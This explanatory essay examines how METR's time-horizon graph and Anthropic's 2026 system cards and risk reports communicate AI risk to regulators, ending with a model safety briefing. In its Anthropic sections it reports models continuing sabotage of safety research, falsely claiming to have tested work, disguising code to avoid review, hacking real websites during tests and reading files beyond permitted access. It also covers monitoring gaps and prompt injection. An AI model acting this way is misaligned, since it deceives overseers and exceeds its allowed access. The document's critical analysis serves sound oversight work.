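Both journalists and specialists have made mistakes of this kind. In February 2026 the radio station Coast FM reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months (*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*). METR had measured a doubling in the length of software tasks, not in quality. The research group Epoch AI, in *METR Time Horizons*, defines the figure as "the longest task that the model can complete". By that definition GPT-5's figure would probably be longer than 2 hours 17 minutes,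 because the model succeeded every time on a third of the tasks around that length.

*MIT Technology Review* wrote that people had often misinterpreted METR's original time horizon graph because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why the caveats stayed behind

METR discussed several of these limits in the 2025 paper and answered common questions below the graph. One likely reason the answers didn't spread is that people shared the graph without them. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of the graph on X.

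Distance between an estimate and its range can't fully explain why readers neglect the range. METR announced Opus 4.5's horizon with the confidence interval in the same sentence, but Kwa still had to remind readers that METR meant the error bars to be taken seriously. Similarly, many estimates by readers of the IPCC's sentences fell outside the range printed beside the probability term. "About five hours" is also easier to repeat than an interval from under two hours to over twenty.

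Expressing the time horizon in hours probably makes it easier to misread. Few people would assume they understood a score of 169 on an unfamiliar index, but "five hours" sounds complete because everyone knows what an hour is. Readers therefore have no obvious reason to ask whose hours they are or how often the AI succeeds. The 50% success rate is part of the definition, but it is easy to treat as a technical footnote.

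The caveats are also hard to combine. Allowing for errors in task lengths might lower recent horizons by about 30%, while in ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. The caveat about other kinds of work involves factors of 40 to 100, and the one about messy jobs has no agreed number. A reader can't turn these into a corrected figure in ten minutes. They will probably either ignore the caveats or decide that the graph is worthless. Dismissing the graph would also be a mistake, because the trend holds despite most of the caveats.

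These explanations are guesses. Kwa and the journalists report misreadings they came across, but nobody has measured how common these are among people who use the graph or among regulators. No experiment has compared readers who saw the caveats with readers who saw only the number. A simple experiment would tell both groups that a model has a five-hour horizon and ask whether they would trust it with a four-hour job. Without it, we can't tell whether the caveats improved readers' judgment, or whether the people who made mistakes had seen them.

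### Declining to give an exact figure

In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hrs" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, without highlighting an exact estimate. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long. METR also added a notice to the graph that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

Reporting "at least 16 hours" resembles the coarsening that helped loan specialists, but the researchers in that experiment chose cut-offs to suit the decision people had to make. METR's cut-off marks the point where its tests stop working. An official who wants to know whether a model could carry out a month-long project learns little from it, except that METR can't rule it out with these tasks. Reporting the figure this way is still more honest than giving a precise one such as 22 hours, which people would have repeated without the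 warning.

METR had already left some models off the graph. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as having no time horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat the graph as a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. Readers who miss this explanation could mistake a model's absence from the graph for a lack of progress.

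For Anthropic's later models, METR mostly gave its conclusions in words. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. According to METR's summary, these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. METR also thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may be more useful to an official than a time horizon in hours, because it concerns the capability they are worried about.

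METR's evidence also changed. Its September summary for Mythos 5.1 rests mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests. In its November summary, METR called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks with answers that can be checked. METR again relied partly on Anthropic's information, and it disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text before METR signed it off.

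Readers can't mistake a verdict in words for a number of working hours. But "substantial step" has no published range, so two readers could agree with it while imagining very different models. The IPCC's likelihood phrases have the same weakness when they appear without their probability scale.

METR had declined to give exact figures in a range it couldn't measure, so other people made their own estimates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes estimates that convert newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons. At an 80% success rate, Naam found, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, but part of the difference is to be expected from METR's caveats, since the companies measured messy work for real employees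 and METR's tasks are tidy and marked by computer. The estimates are also not METR's measurements and had none of its error bars.

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks to the graph, along with open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nevertheless "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

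This time METR put a caveat in the full title, where it added that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure, and Newsroom America's headline also had one, ending "but Lag on Judgment". The article still describes the original graph as showing the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete", and doesn't mention the 50% success threshold.

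## Anthropic's 2026 system cards and risk reports

Time horizons are published with a range, but Anthropic rates the most serious risks from its models in words such as "low" and "very low", and explains its choice of word over tens or hundreds of pages. In June 2026 it corrected one of these words in a published card, and in August it changed the rating itself. Outside researchers who examined the details found problems that the summaries had understated or omitted.

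### How the June card is laid out

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

The executive summary, about 800 words long, is on pages 3 and 4, after the title page and a list of corrections. The table of contents fills the next seven pages. Pages 15 to 56 cover the catastrophic risks that Anthropic tracks under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing them. The alignment assessment, which reports how the model behaved in tests, is the longest part at 119 pages. The section on capabilities is 56 pages long, and the section on the model's welfare is 34. The alignment risk update, where Anthropic arrives at the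 rating that journalists quote, is five pages long.

An official with ten minutes could read the summary and perhaps three more pages. The best three would be pages 16 to 18, where Anthropic gives its conclusion on each catastrophic risk and its main reservations. The summary has no page references, so the official would have to find those pages in the table of contents.

### What the summary leaves for later pages

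In the summary, Anthropic writes that the model's capabilities in AI research are "on the expected trendline of improvement". On page 17 it writes that the model's score on an index of many benchmarks "departs from the historical capability-over-time trend". The caption of a graph on page 46 is consistent with page 17, but on page 51 Anthropic writes that the model is on the established trend.

These statements can be reconciled. Claude Mythos Preview, released to a few customers in April, was well above the trend line for earlier models, and Mythos 5 is above that line by a similar amount. If AI were speeding up its own development, Mythos 5 should be further above the line than Mythos Preview was. Anthropic's conclusion therefore still stands, but Mythos 5 is on trend only if the trend includes April's jump, which the summary doesn't mention.

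The summary also describes METR's testing as consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. This is true, but the testing is weak support because METR's tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. On page 51, METR adds that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

Anthropic's own tests had the same weakness. It had built a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous abilities in models that failed them. Mythos 5 passed the top human threshold on all but one, a compiler task on which it scored 85.3% against a threshold of 90%. On page 47 Anthropic acknowledges that the tasks no longer provide evidence that the model falls short of its risk threshold. Anthropic instead bases that conclusion on staff experience with the model and on measures of how fast its own research is moving, some of which it keeps private for competitive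 reasons.

On alignment risk, Anthropic mentions in the summary that releasing Fable 5 to everyone has opened "new pathways from which harm could arise". Pages 54 to 56 describe two, in which the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic thinks both are unlikely, mainly because it found no sign that the model has such goals and because governments adopt new technology slowly. But it considers monitoring only a weak protection on both pathways, since it sees much less of how outside organisations use its models. It also can't fully rule out that someone has planted a hidden behaviour in the model through its training data. An official in a government that uses Claude might care about this passage more than any other in the card, but couldn't tell from the summary that it exists.

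The summary is better on biological weapons. Anthropic says there that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, that this is "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The rating, "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty", does not appear until page 18. The result that Anthropic considered its strongest warning sign is on page 23. In an exercise on protecting rice from an engineered disease, two of three teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 did better than all three teams that included specialists.

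### "Low" and "very low"

When the card came out on 9 June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "low" in the summary, the page that most people read, and "very low" on pages 16, 52 and 56. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" to match the body of the card.

This table follows the rating through Anthropic's publications in 2026:

| Date | Document | Alignment risk | What Anthropic added |
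|---|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report, about 100 pages | Very low | Not negligible |
| 7 April | Update for Claude Mythos Preview, about 60 pages | Very low | Higher than for previous models |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, 319 pages | Low (in the summary) | New pathways for harm |
| 25 June | The same card, corrected | Very low | New pathways for harm |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 card | Very low | Higher than for previous Sonnet models |
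| 14 August | Risk Report, 186 pages | Low | Less certainty after security incidents |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, about 210 pages | Low | The same reason |

Readers going from the June card to the August report would have seen the risk go up if they had read the card's corrected edition, but no change if they had read the first edition. Anthropic still described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low on 24 July, in its card for Claude Opus 5.

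The mistake in June may have been easy to make because Anthropic had used "low" and "very low" loosely before. In a table in its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated three of the four main risks "very low", sometimes adding "but not negligible", and the fourth "low". On the next page it described all four as "low". If "low" includes "very low", as the IPCC's "likely" includes "very likely", the June summary was imprecise but not false. By correcting it, Anthropic treated the words as separate grades. In September it made this explicit by rating alignment risk "low rather than very low". But in the same summary it wrote that it would "continue to assess" the risk from automated AI research as low, although it had rated that risk "very low" in February's table.

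Anthropic also uses "low" to describe different things. In its launch announcement for the June models, it called Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour "low", referring to how often the model misbehaved in tests, while the rating in the card refers to the risk that misbehaviour contributes to a catastrophe.

Anthropic used examples to explain the likelihoods behind its ratings. In February it wrote that sabotage with catastrophic consequences would be "very unlikely" if AI models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, but "highly plausible" if models worked like senior engineers with very little oversight. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, gives nearly the same two examples but replaces "highly plausible" with "higher", which removes one of the few fixed points on the scale.

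The clearest number in these passages is Anthropic's example of severity, a 50% or greater increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The "very low" rating therefore applies to events that would themselves make a catastrophe much more likely, and such events are hard to picture.

The stakes determine whether the difference between the two words matters. The official in the earlier example, who needed a model to be only 75% likely to be safe, would probably approve it under either word. If approving an unsafe model did 999 times as much harm as approving a safe one did good, the model would have to be 99.9% likely to be safe. An official who took "low" to mean a 1% risk and "very low" to mean a 0.05% risk would then approve a model rated "very low" but not one rated "low".

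### Why the rating changed in August

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the August argument claim by claim. Anthropic divided the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in most situations, and unknown misalignment that would show up only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected harm is

probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

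thezvi accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. Anthropic filled them in with words. It judged the second kind of misalignment "very unlikely", and thought safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm from it. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance that it exists and a 30% chance that safeguards fail, which multiply to 0.3%. Another might take it to mean 10% and 60%, which multiply to 6%. The two readers agree with every word of the argument and are a factor of 20 apart.

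According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" out of caution, because it had become less certain. Axios reported that the reason was recent cybersecurity incidents. After a security failure at OpenAI, Anthropic had reviewed old evaluations and found three cases in which its models had hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. Casar asked whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

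There were three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, and thezvi objected that Anthropic hadn't noticed them at the time. Part of Anthropic's case for safety was that its monitoring would have caught serious misbehaviour, so the low rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

Suppose there is a 1 in 11 chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, or odds of 1 to 10. If monitoring would catch such a problem 95% of the time, a clean record is 20 times more probable for a model without the problem than for one with it. The odds fall to 1 to 200, or about 0.5%. If monitoring would catch it only half the time, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds fall only to 1 to 20, or about 5%. So news about the quality of the monitoring can raise the risk tenfold even if the models themselves are no worse. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic published no such calculation.)

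In the September card's summary, Anthropic explained the change from "very low" to "low" in the sentence after the rating. Without that explanation, readers couldn't have told whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less sure of its evidence.

### The CAISS analysis

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysis, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that the card overstates how far outsiders can verify its results and understates how serious some safety regressions are. For example, outsiders cannot reproduce many of the best benchmark scores because the scores depend on Anthropic's private test set-ups or on large computing budgets.

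The regressions are safety tests on which Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models. According to the article, Anthropic reported them "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The article gives three examples, which the card supports to different degrees.

The first is from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. The criticism is fair here, because the card's summary doesn't mention this, and on page 53 Anthropic writes only that the model compromised safety research "at higher rates than prior models" and refers readers to a section that begins on page 129.

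But the article also makes the result sound worse than it was. It says the model "actively works against" attempts to test it. The card describes a test in which someone else had written the opening steps of an attempt to compromise research, and the testers measured how often the model continued it. Anthropic therefore did not consider the result actively dangerous, and it had seen similar results with earlier models. The article also gives the ratio without the rates behind it. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but a regulator would react to them very differently. Still, a model that continues sabotage is worse than one that stops, and an AI agent working in a team may well inherit a task that another agent has started badly.

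In the second example, CAISS found that the model had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reports this in the summary, on page 3, and adds that changes to the model's instructions in Anthropic's own app had largely fixed the problem. The paragraph opens with the reassuring statement that the models "perform similarly to our previous models", but anyone who read all of it would have learned about the regression.

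The third is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system is reading. CAISS found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking these attacks. In the summary, Anthropic highlights that Mythos 5 got the best result yet on an outside company's prompt injection test. It also writes that the model scored "in between" Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. This means Mythos 5 did worse than one of them, but few readers would notice the regression from that wording.

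The CAISS researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem common to the leading developers. They credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. But they criticise it for leaving out some contamination details that it had disclosed before.

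### METR's review of the February report

In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Opus 4.6 had already passed most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. METR, which reviewed the argument, recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, which it considered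 closer to "very low". Nothing else in these documents comes as close to defining the phrase numerically.

The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other 11, to clarify their answers. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no evidence that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but noted that people may be more reluctant to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

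METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without giving evidence, that AI research would be the first dangerous field in which automation appeared.

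METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research. An official could truthfully tell a minister either that METR agreed with Anthropic or that METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but each statement needs the other as a qualifier. A regulator who has to decide before a model's release also wouldn't have evidence from public use.

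Anthropic responded mostly through the review process. After seeing METR's draft, it planned to revise its public report, and METR wrote a second, longer version of the review that accounted for the expected changes, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This version omits the complaint about the miscounted answer but keeps the objections to the survey's design and to the argument, and the conclusion that the evidence was inadequate. METR advises readers to use the original version.

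By June, Anthropic had changed its argument. In the Mythos 5 system card, it relied on how staff had used the model, with five worked examples of the model's failings, and on finding no sign that AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In one example, the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. These examples give readers more to check than a survey total does, and the test for doubled speed partly addresses METR's point about partial automation. Neither document shows whether METR's review prompted the changes.

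### The case for publishing everything

Nobody could have found most of these problems in a two-page document. Readers could see that "low" was wrong in June only because Anthropic had also published the pages where it argued for "very low". CAISS could identify regressions because Anthropic had also reported its tests for earlier models. The system card for Opus 4.6 reported that 11 employees first chose the lowest answer and five didn't.

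Anthropic's fastest correction was to a safeguard that users couldn't see. In the first edition of the June card, Anthropic disclosed that it would silently limit Fable 5's help with developing rival AI models. The software developer Willison (2026) objected the next day to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and quoted Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and by 11 June Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that an older Claude model would answer instead, with a notice to people using the app, and had rewritten the card to match. Simula's article still lists the hidden version among the card's faults, which is accurate for the 9 June edition but not for its replacement. If Anthropic had published only a summary, it could have kept the limit in place for much longer before anyone worked out why the model was giving poor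 answers.

Publishing the detail also makes it harder for a developer to forget its mistakes. In the June card, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had affected every earlier run of a test in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The correction raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 35-fold to 51-fold. Anthropic also admitted that it had printed the wrong score in an earlier card for another model.

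The official can benefit from the 319-page card without reading it, because specialists read it and tell everyone else. Specialists do better with more material, as the researchers who knew the flaw in the apartment formula did. More material also gives a developer more chances to contradict itself. The summary and page 46 conflict over the trendline, and readers would not have seen this useful evidence in a much shorter, more polished card.

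The argument also applies to bad cards. Someone can check a shoddy card, quote it a year later and compare it with the next one, which is impossible if the developer publishes nothing. Publishing a weak argument also commits the developer to it. Anthropic did this with its survey, and METR could then explain what a better argument would need. If critics are harsher on a developer that publishes 319 pages with mistakes than on one that publishes ten pages without any, other developers will learn to publish ten. Nearly all the problems described here are Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic disclosed enough for people to find them. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, changed his mind in August. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones he read about, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them.

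This is a strong case, but a shoddy system card can still mislead a reader. The official who trusted an auditor's worthless flags did worse than one who ignored them. The public as a whole may gain from a bad card while a reader who takes it at face value loses, at least until a specialist publishes a correction. The correction about the hidden safeguard took two days and the one about the word "low" took 16, so an official with a meeting on 10 June would have had neither.

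Anthropic's published material was also not enough to expose the survey's worst flaws, since METR learned how the questions and answers were worded from material that the company shared privately. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. According to thezvi, the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

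The June card, the August report and the September card total more than 700 pages in under three months, which is a problem even for specialists. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the hidden safeguard as falling "under the fold" of the June card. In August, most journalists led with the rating's change from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article argues that the rating drew attention away from the most serious disclosure, in Section 4 of the report, that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

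Anthropic's four-page September summary is twice as long as June's and more candid. It reports that an outside tester caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The summary describes it in the same paragraph as the model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, which is the kind of mixture that made drug side effects seem milder.

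## Writing a short safety briefing for a regulator

Anthropic chose the length of its September summary and which incidents to put in the same paragraph. Rules in California and Europe call for developers to summarise their safety work but leave most of these choices to them.

### What developers have to report

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish a transparency report with each new one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

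The law sets no length or format for these summaries, and a developer can comply by including them in a system card. An official might have to search a 319-page document to find them.

The same developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. These summaries sound more like briefings, but they are confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis, so outsiders can't judge how good they are. SB 53 does call for "a short and plain statement" when a developer reports a critical safety incident.

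The EU's AI Office receives much more. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, calls for developers to submit a full Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. Following the Code is optional because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

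The Model Report includes all test results that bear on the risks, a description of how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a developer from showing only its best cases, but the samples seldom include rare failures. If a model gave 3 harmful answers in 3,000 attempts, five random samples would include one of them in about 1 report in 200. Under the Code, the report should also include any particular runs that matter for understanding a risk.

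A developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office agrees and the developer first sends an interim version. The interim version contains the developer's case that the risks are acceptable but need not contain the test results. An official may therefore read the conclusion up to three weeks before the evidence.

The Code also mentions a "summarised version" of the Model Report, but it is meant for the public. Developers publish it only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and it needs only high-level descriptions of the results.

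The US accord of September 2026 is voluntary and two pages long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board that receives all their reports. The article mentions no report to the government or the public. The six companies that signed have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The White House also has a framework for evaluating models but decided not to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether officials who use it get a summary.

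Developers don't share a format that officials could get used to. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from the website Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names. The paper proposes 20 to 30 core fields that every developer of a high-impact model would fill in.

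### Tests of shorter formats

Several groups have designed short documents about AI for people without technical training, and at least one has tested its design against a full report. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, made a card that gives an AI system's purpose and its risk level under EU law, then its benefits, its risks and the measures against them, and where to report problems. They chose its contents with 12 people in three focus groups.

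They then gave 235 people either the card or a full impact assessment report and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing the system. The participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails, and participants strongly preferred the card.

Bogucka and colleagues chose a realistic task, since compliance experts do write such emails. But a clear, well-argued email can recommend the wrong decision. Speed, email quality and preference measure a format's usability, but not whether its readers are right more often or whether their confidence matches their accuracy. The card also differed from the report in length, layout and wording, so it is unclear which of these helped.

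A short briefing may also lower readers' trust in the AI. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than short ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading a short one. Whether that is a drawback depends on how much trust the AI deserved.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that presents the same test results differently to researchers and to policy readers. They drew on 52 papers and on interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The interviews showed which details each kind of reader needed and which were optional. They are a good guide to what readers want, but the drug and reasoning experiments found that people can prefer a format or feel reassured by it without judging better.

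The site also flags missing information, such as the test settings another group would need to repeat a result. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the site's 5% threshold about half the time. A briefing should therefore identify who ran a test, because someone else might have got a different figure.

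Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, come closest to addressing how to interpret a safety test that finds no problems. They distinguish chance variation, which can be described statistically, from lack of knowledge, which often can't. In the studies of AI hiring tools they reviewed, 75% of reported results had no estimate of variability. They propose an AI Risk Report Card that covers both kinds of uncertainty, but say it still needs to be tested to see whether it works.

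### Three thousand clean attempts

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests whether its model will help with biological weapons. Testers make 3,000 attempts and the model never gives a harmful answer.

The true rate of harmful answers may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is

(1 − r)^3000

If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.1% (3/3,000), the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent attempts would be about 5%. A higher rate would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. For any large number of independent attempts without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate 95% upper bound.

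The developer also thinks there is a 5% chance that the test did not reflect how real attackers would ask. Perhaps the testers asked direct questions, while an attacker would spread a request over a long conversation. If so, the 3,000 attempts are almost no evidence of the real risk. Suppose real attackers would then succeed 200 times in 1,000.

Imagine 100 models with this same clean record, each of which receives 1,000 harmful requests from real attackers:

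| | Models | Harmful answers per model | Total harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test was sound | 95 | At most 1 | 95 |
| Test missed how attackers ask | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All | 100 | About 11 on average | 1,095 |

Five models give 91% of the harmful answers. The average rate of harmful answers is about 11 in 1,000, eleven times the upper bound from the test. The larger source of error determines the total, as when a laboratory's error rate is much higher than the chance of a coincidental DNA match.

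Suppose the official asks for more safeguards whenever a model would answer more than 5 harmful requests in 1,000. The model is well within that limit on the test's figure, but it fails on the average, which is 11 in 1,000. Ten times as many clean attempts would lower the average only to 10, while halving the chance that the test missed something would lower it to 6.

The 200 is a guess at how many times in 1,000 attackers would succeed if the test had missed something. If the true figure were below about 80, the average would be within the official's limit. Below about 19, the bound from the test would add more to the average than the miss would. An official who wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1 request in 1,000 succeeds doesn't need the guess. The clean record supports that with 95% confidence only if the test was sound, which is itself 95% likely, so the overall confidence is about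 90%. More attempts would raise this towards 95% but never above it.

The 0.1% upper bound is also too low if the attempts were not independent. If the testers reworded 100 basic ideas 30 times each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they effectively made 100 attempts, and the upper bound is 3%.

Real documents leave out this sort of qualifier too. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a 2024 proposal for plain-language cards by Brooks, Huang and Mace, describes a model trained on images that the nonprofit LAION collected from the internet. The model's card includes a warning that the images may be disturbing and a suggestion that users can filter them with safety tags. It omits the result of a check on 3,000 images with captions, in which the tagging method identified only 4 of 12 harmful items. The warning does include a note that some harmful content may remain, but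 "some" could mean almost none of it or, as in that check, two thirds.

### The same result written twice

A developer might report the invented result like this:

> Model X performed strongly in our biological safeguard tests. It gave no harmful answers in 3,000 attempts (95% upper bound 0.1%), while its predecessor gave 2 in 3,000. It also refused fewer harmless biology questions (1.9% against 2.3%), and graders found its refusals more courteous. Testers wrote prompts in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and we reran 14 Spanish prompts affected by a formatting error. As with any evaluation, these results may not carry over to all real-world conditions. We think there is roughly a 5% chance that our prompts missed the way real attackers would ask, and we are continuing to broaden our coverage. Overall, we consider the risk low.

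Everything in that paragraph is accurate, apart perhaps from the last sentence. Here is a five-line briefing for the same official:

> 1. We expect about 11 in 1,000 harmful requests to get an answer. Your limit is 5 in 1,000.
> 2. Nearly all of this comes from a 5% chance that our test missed how real attackers ask. If it did, we assume about 200 in 1,000 would get an answer.
> 3. If the test was sound, the figure is at most 1 in 1,000, because the model gave no harmful answer in 3,000 attempts.
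> 4. The 5% and the 200 are our judgment, and nobody outside the company has checked them. If the second figure were below 80 instead of 200, the total would be within your limit.
> 5. An outside team writing its own attacks would tell you more than repeating this test. Full results are on pages 40 to 58.

The briefing is slightly longer than the paragraph, so any improvement comes from what it includes and in what order. This table gives the closest evidence for each change:

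| Change | Closest evidence | How far it carries |
|---|---|---|
| The total comes first, not the 0.1% | People judged DNA evidence more accurately when they saw the expected numbers of true and false matches | Partly an extrapolation, because the 5% is a judgment and not a measured error rate |
| Courtesy, wrong refusals and the formatting error move to the full report | Minor side effects made a drug's serious ones seem milder | Partly an extrapolation, because officials may know which items are minor |
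| Numbers replace "low" and "may not carry over" | Ranges beside the IPCC's words reduced misreadings, and a vague caveat cost more trust than a numerical one | Well supported for measured quantities, but an extrapolation for the 5% |
| All rates are per 1,000 | No experiment isolated this | Extrapolation |
| The official's limit is beside the total | Readers couldn't tell a wide unemployment range from a narrow one | Extrapolation, because nobody tested adding a comparison alone |
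| The official learns which assumption could change the decision | A message about the odd layout helped people correct the apartment model | Extrapolation |

The briefing states rates per 1,000 and uses a percentage only for the chance that a test was flawed, so that readers don't confuse the two. In the developer's paragraph, 0.1% is a share of requests and 5% is the chance of a flaw, but both are written as percentages, so a reader might compare or average them. Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". But percentages alone worked just as well in the drug facts box, so ease of understanding can't be the main reason to state rates per 1,000.

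The briefing leaves out the comparison with the earlier model because the difference may be due to chance. A model that averages 2 harmful answers per 3,000 attempts would give none in about 14% of tests of that size.

By Good's theorem, free information is worth having only if it might change a choice, so a briefing needs only the qualifiers that might change the official's decision. The 5% belongs in the briefing because it moves the model across the official's limit. No plausible number of courteous refusals would do that. The writer can apply this rule only if they know what the official is deciding, and a developer writing one system card for everybody doesn't know that.

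The combined figure of 11 harmful requests answered per 1,000 can mislead because it doesn't describe any of the 100 imaginary models. Ninety-five answer at most 1 and five answer 200. An official who sees only the average may think the safeguard is slightly weak, when it probably works well but may be broken. A slightly weak safeguard needs strengthening, while one that may be broken needs a better test first. The next two lines of the briefing therefore explain where the 11 comes from.

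### Who writes the summary

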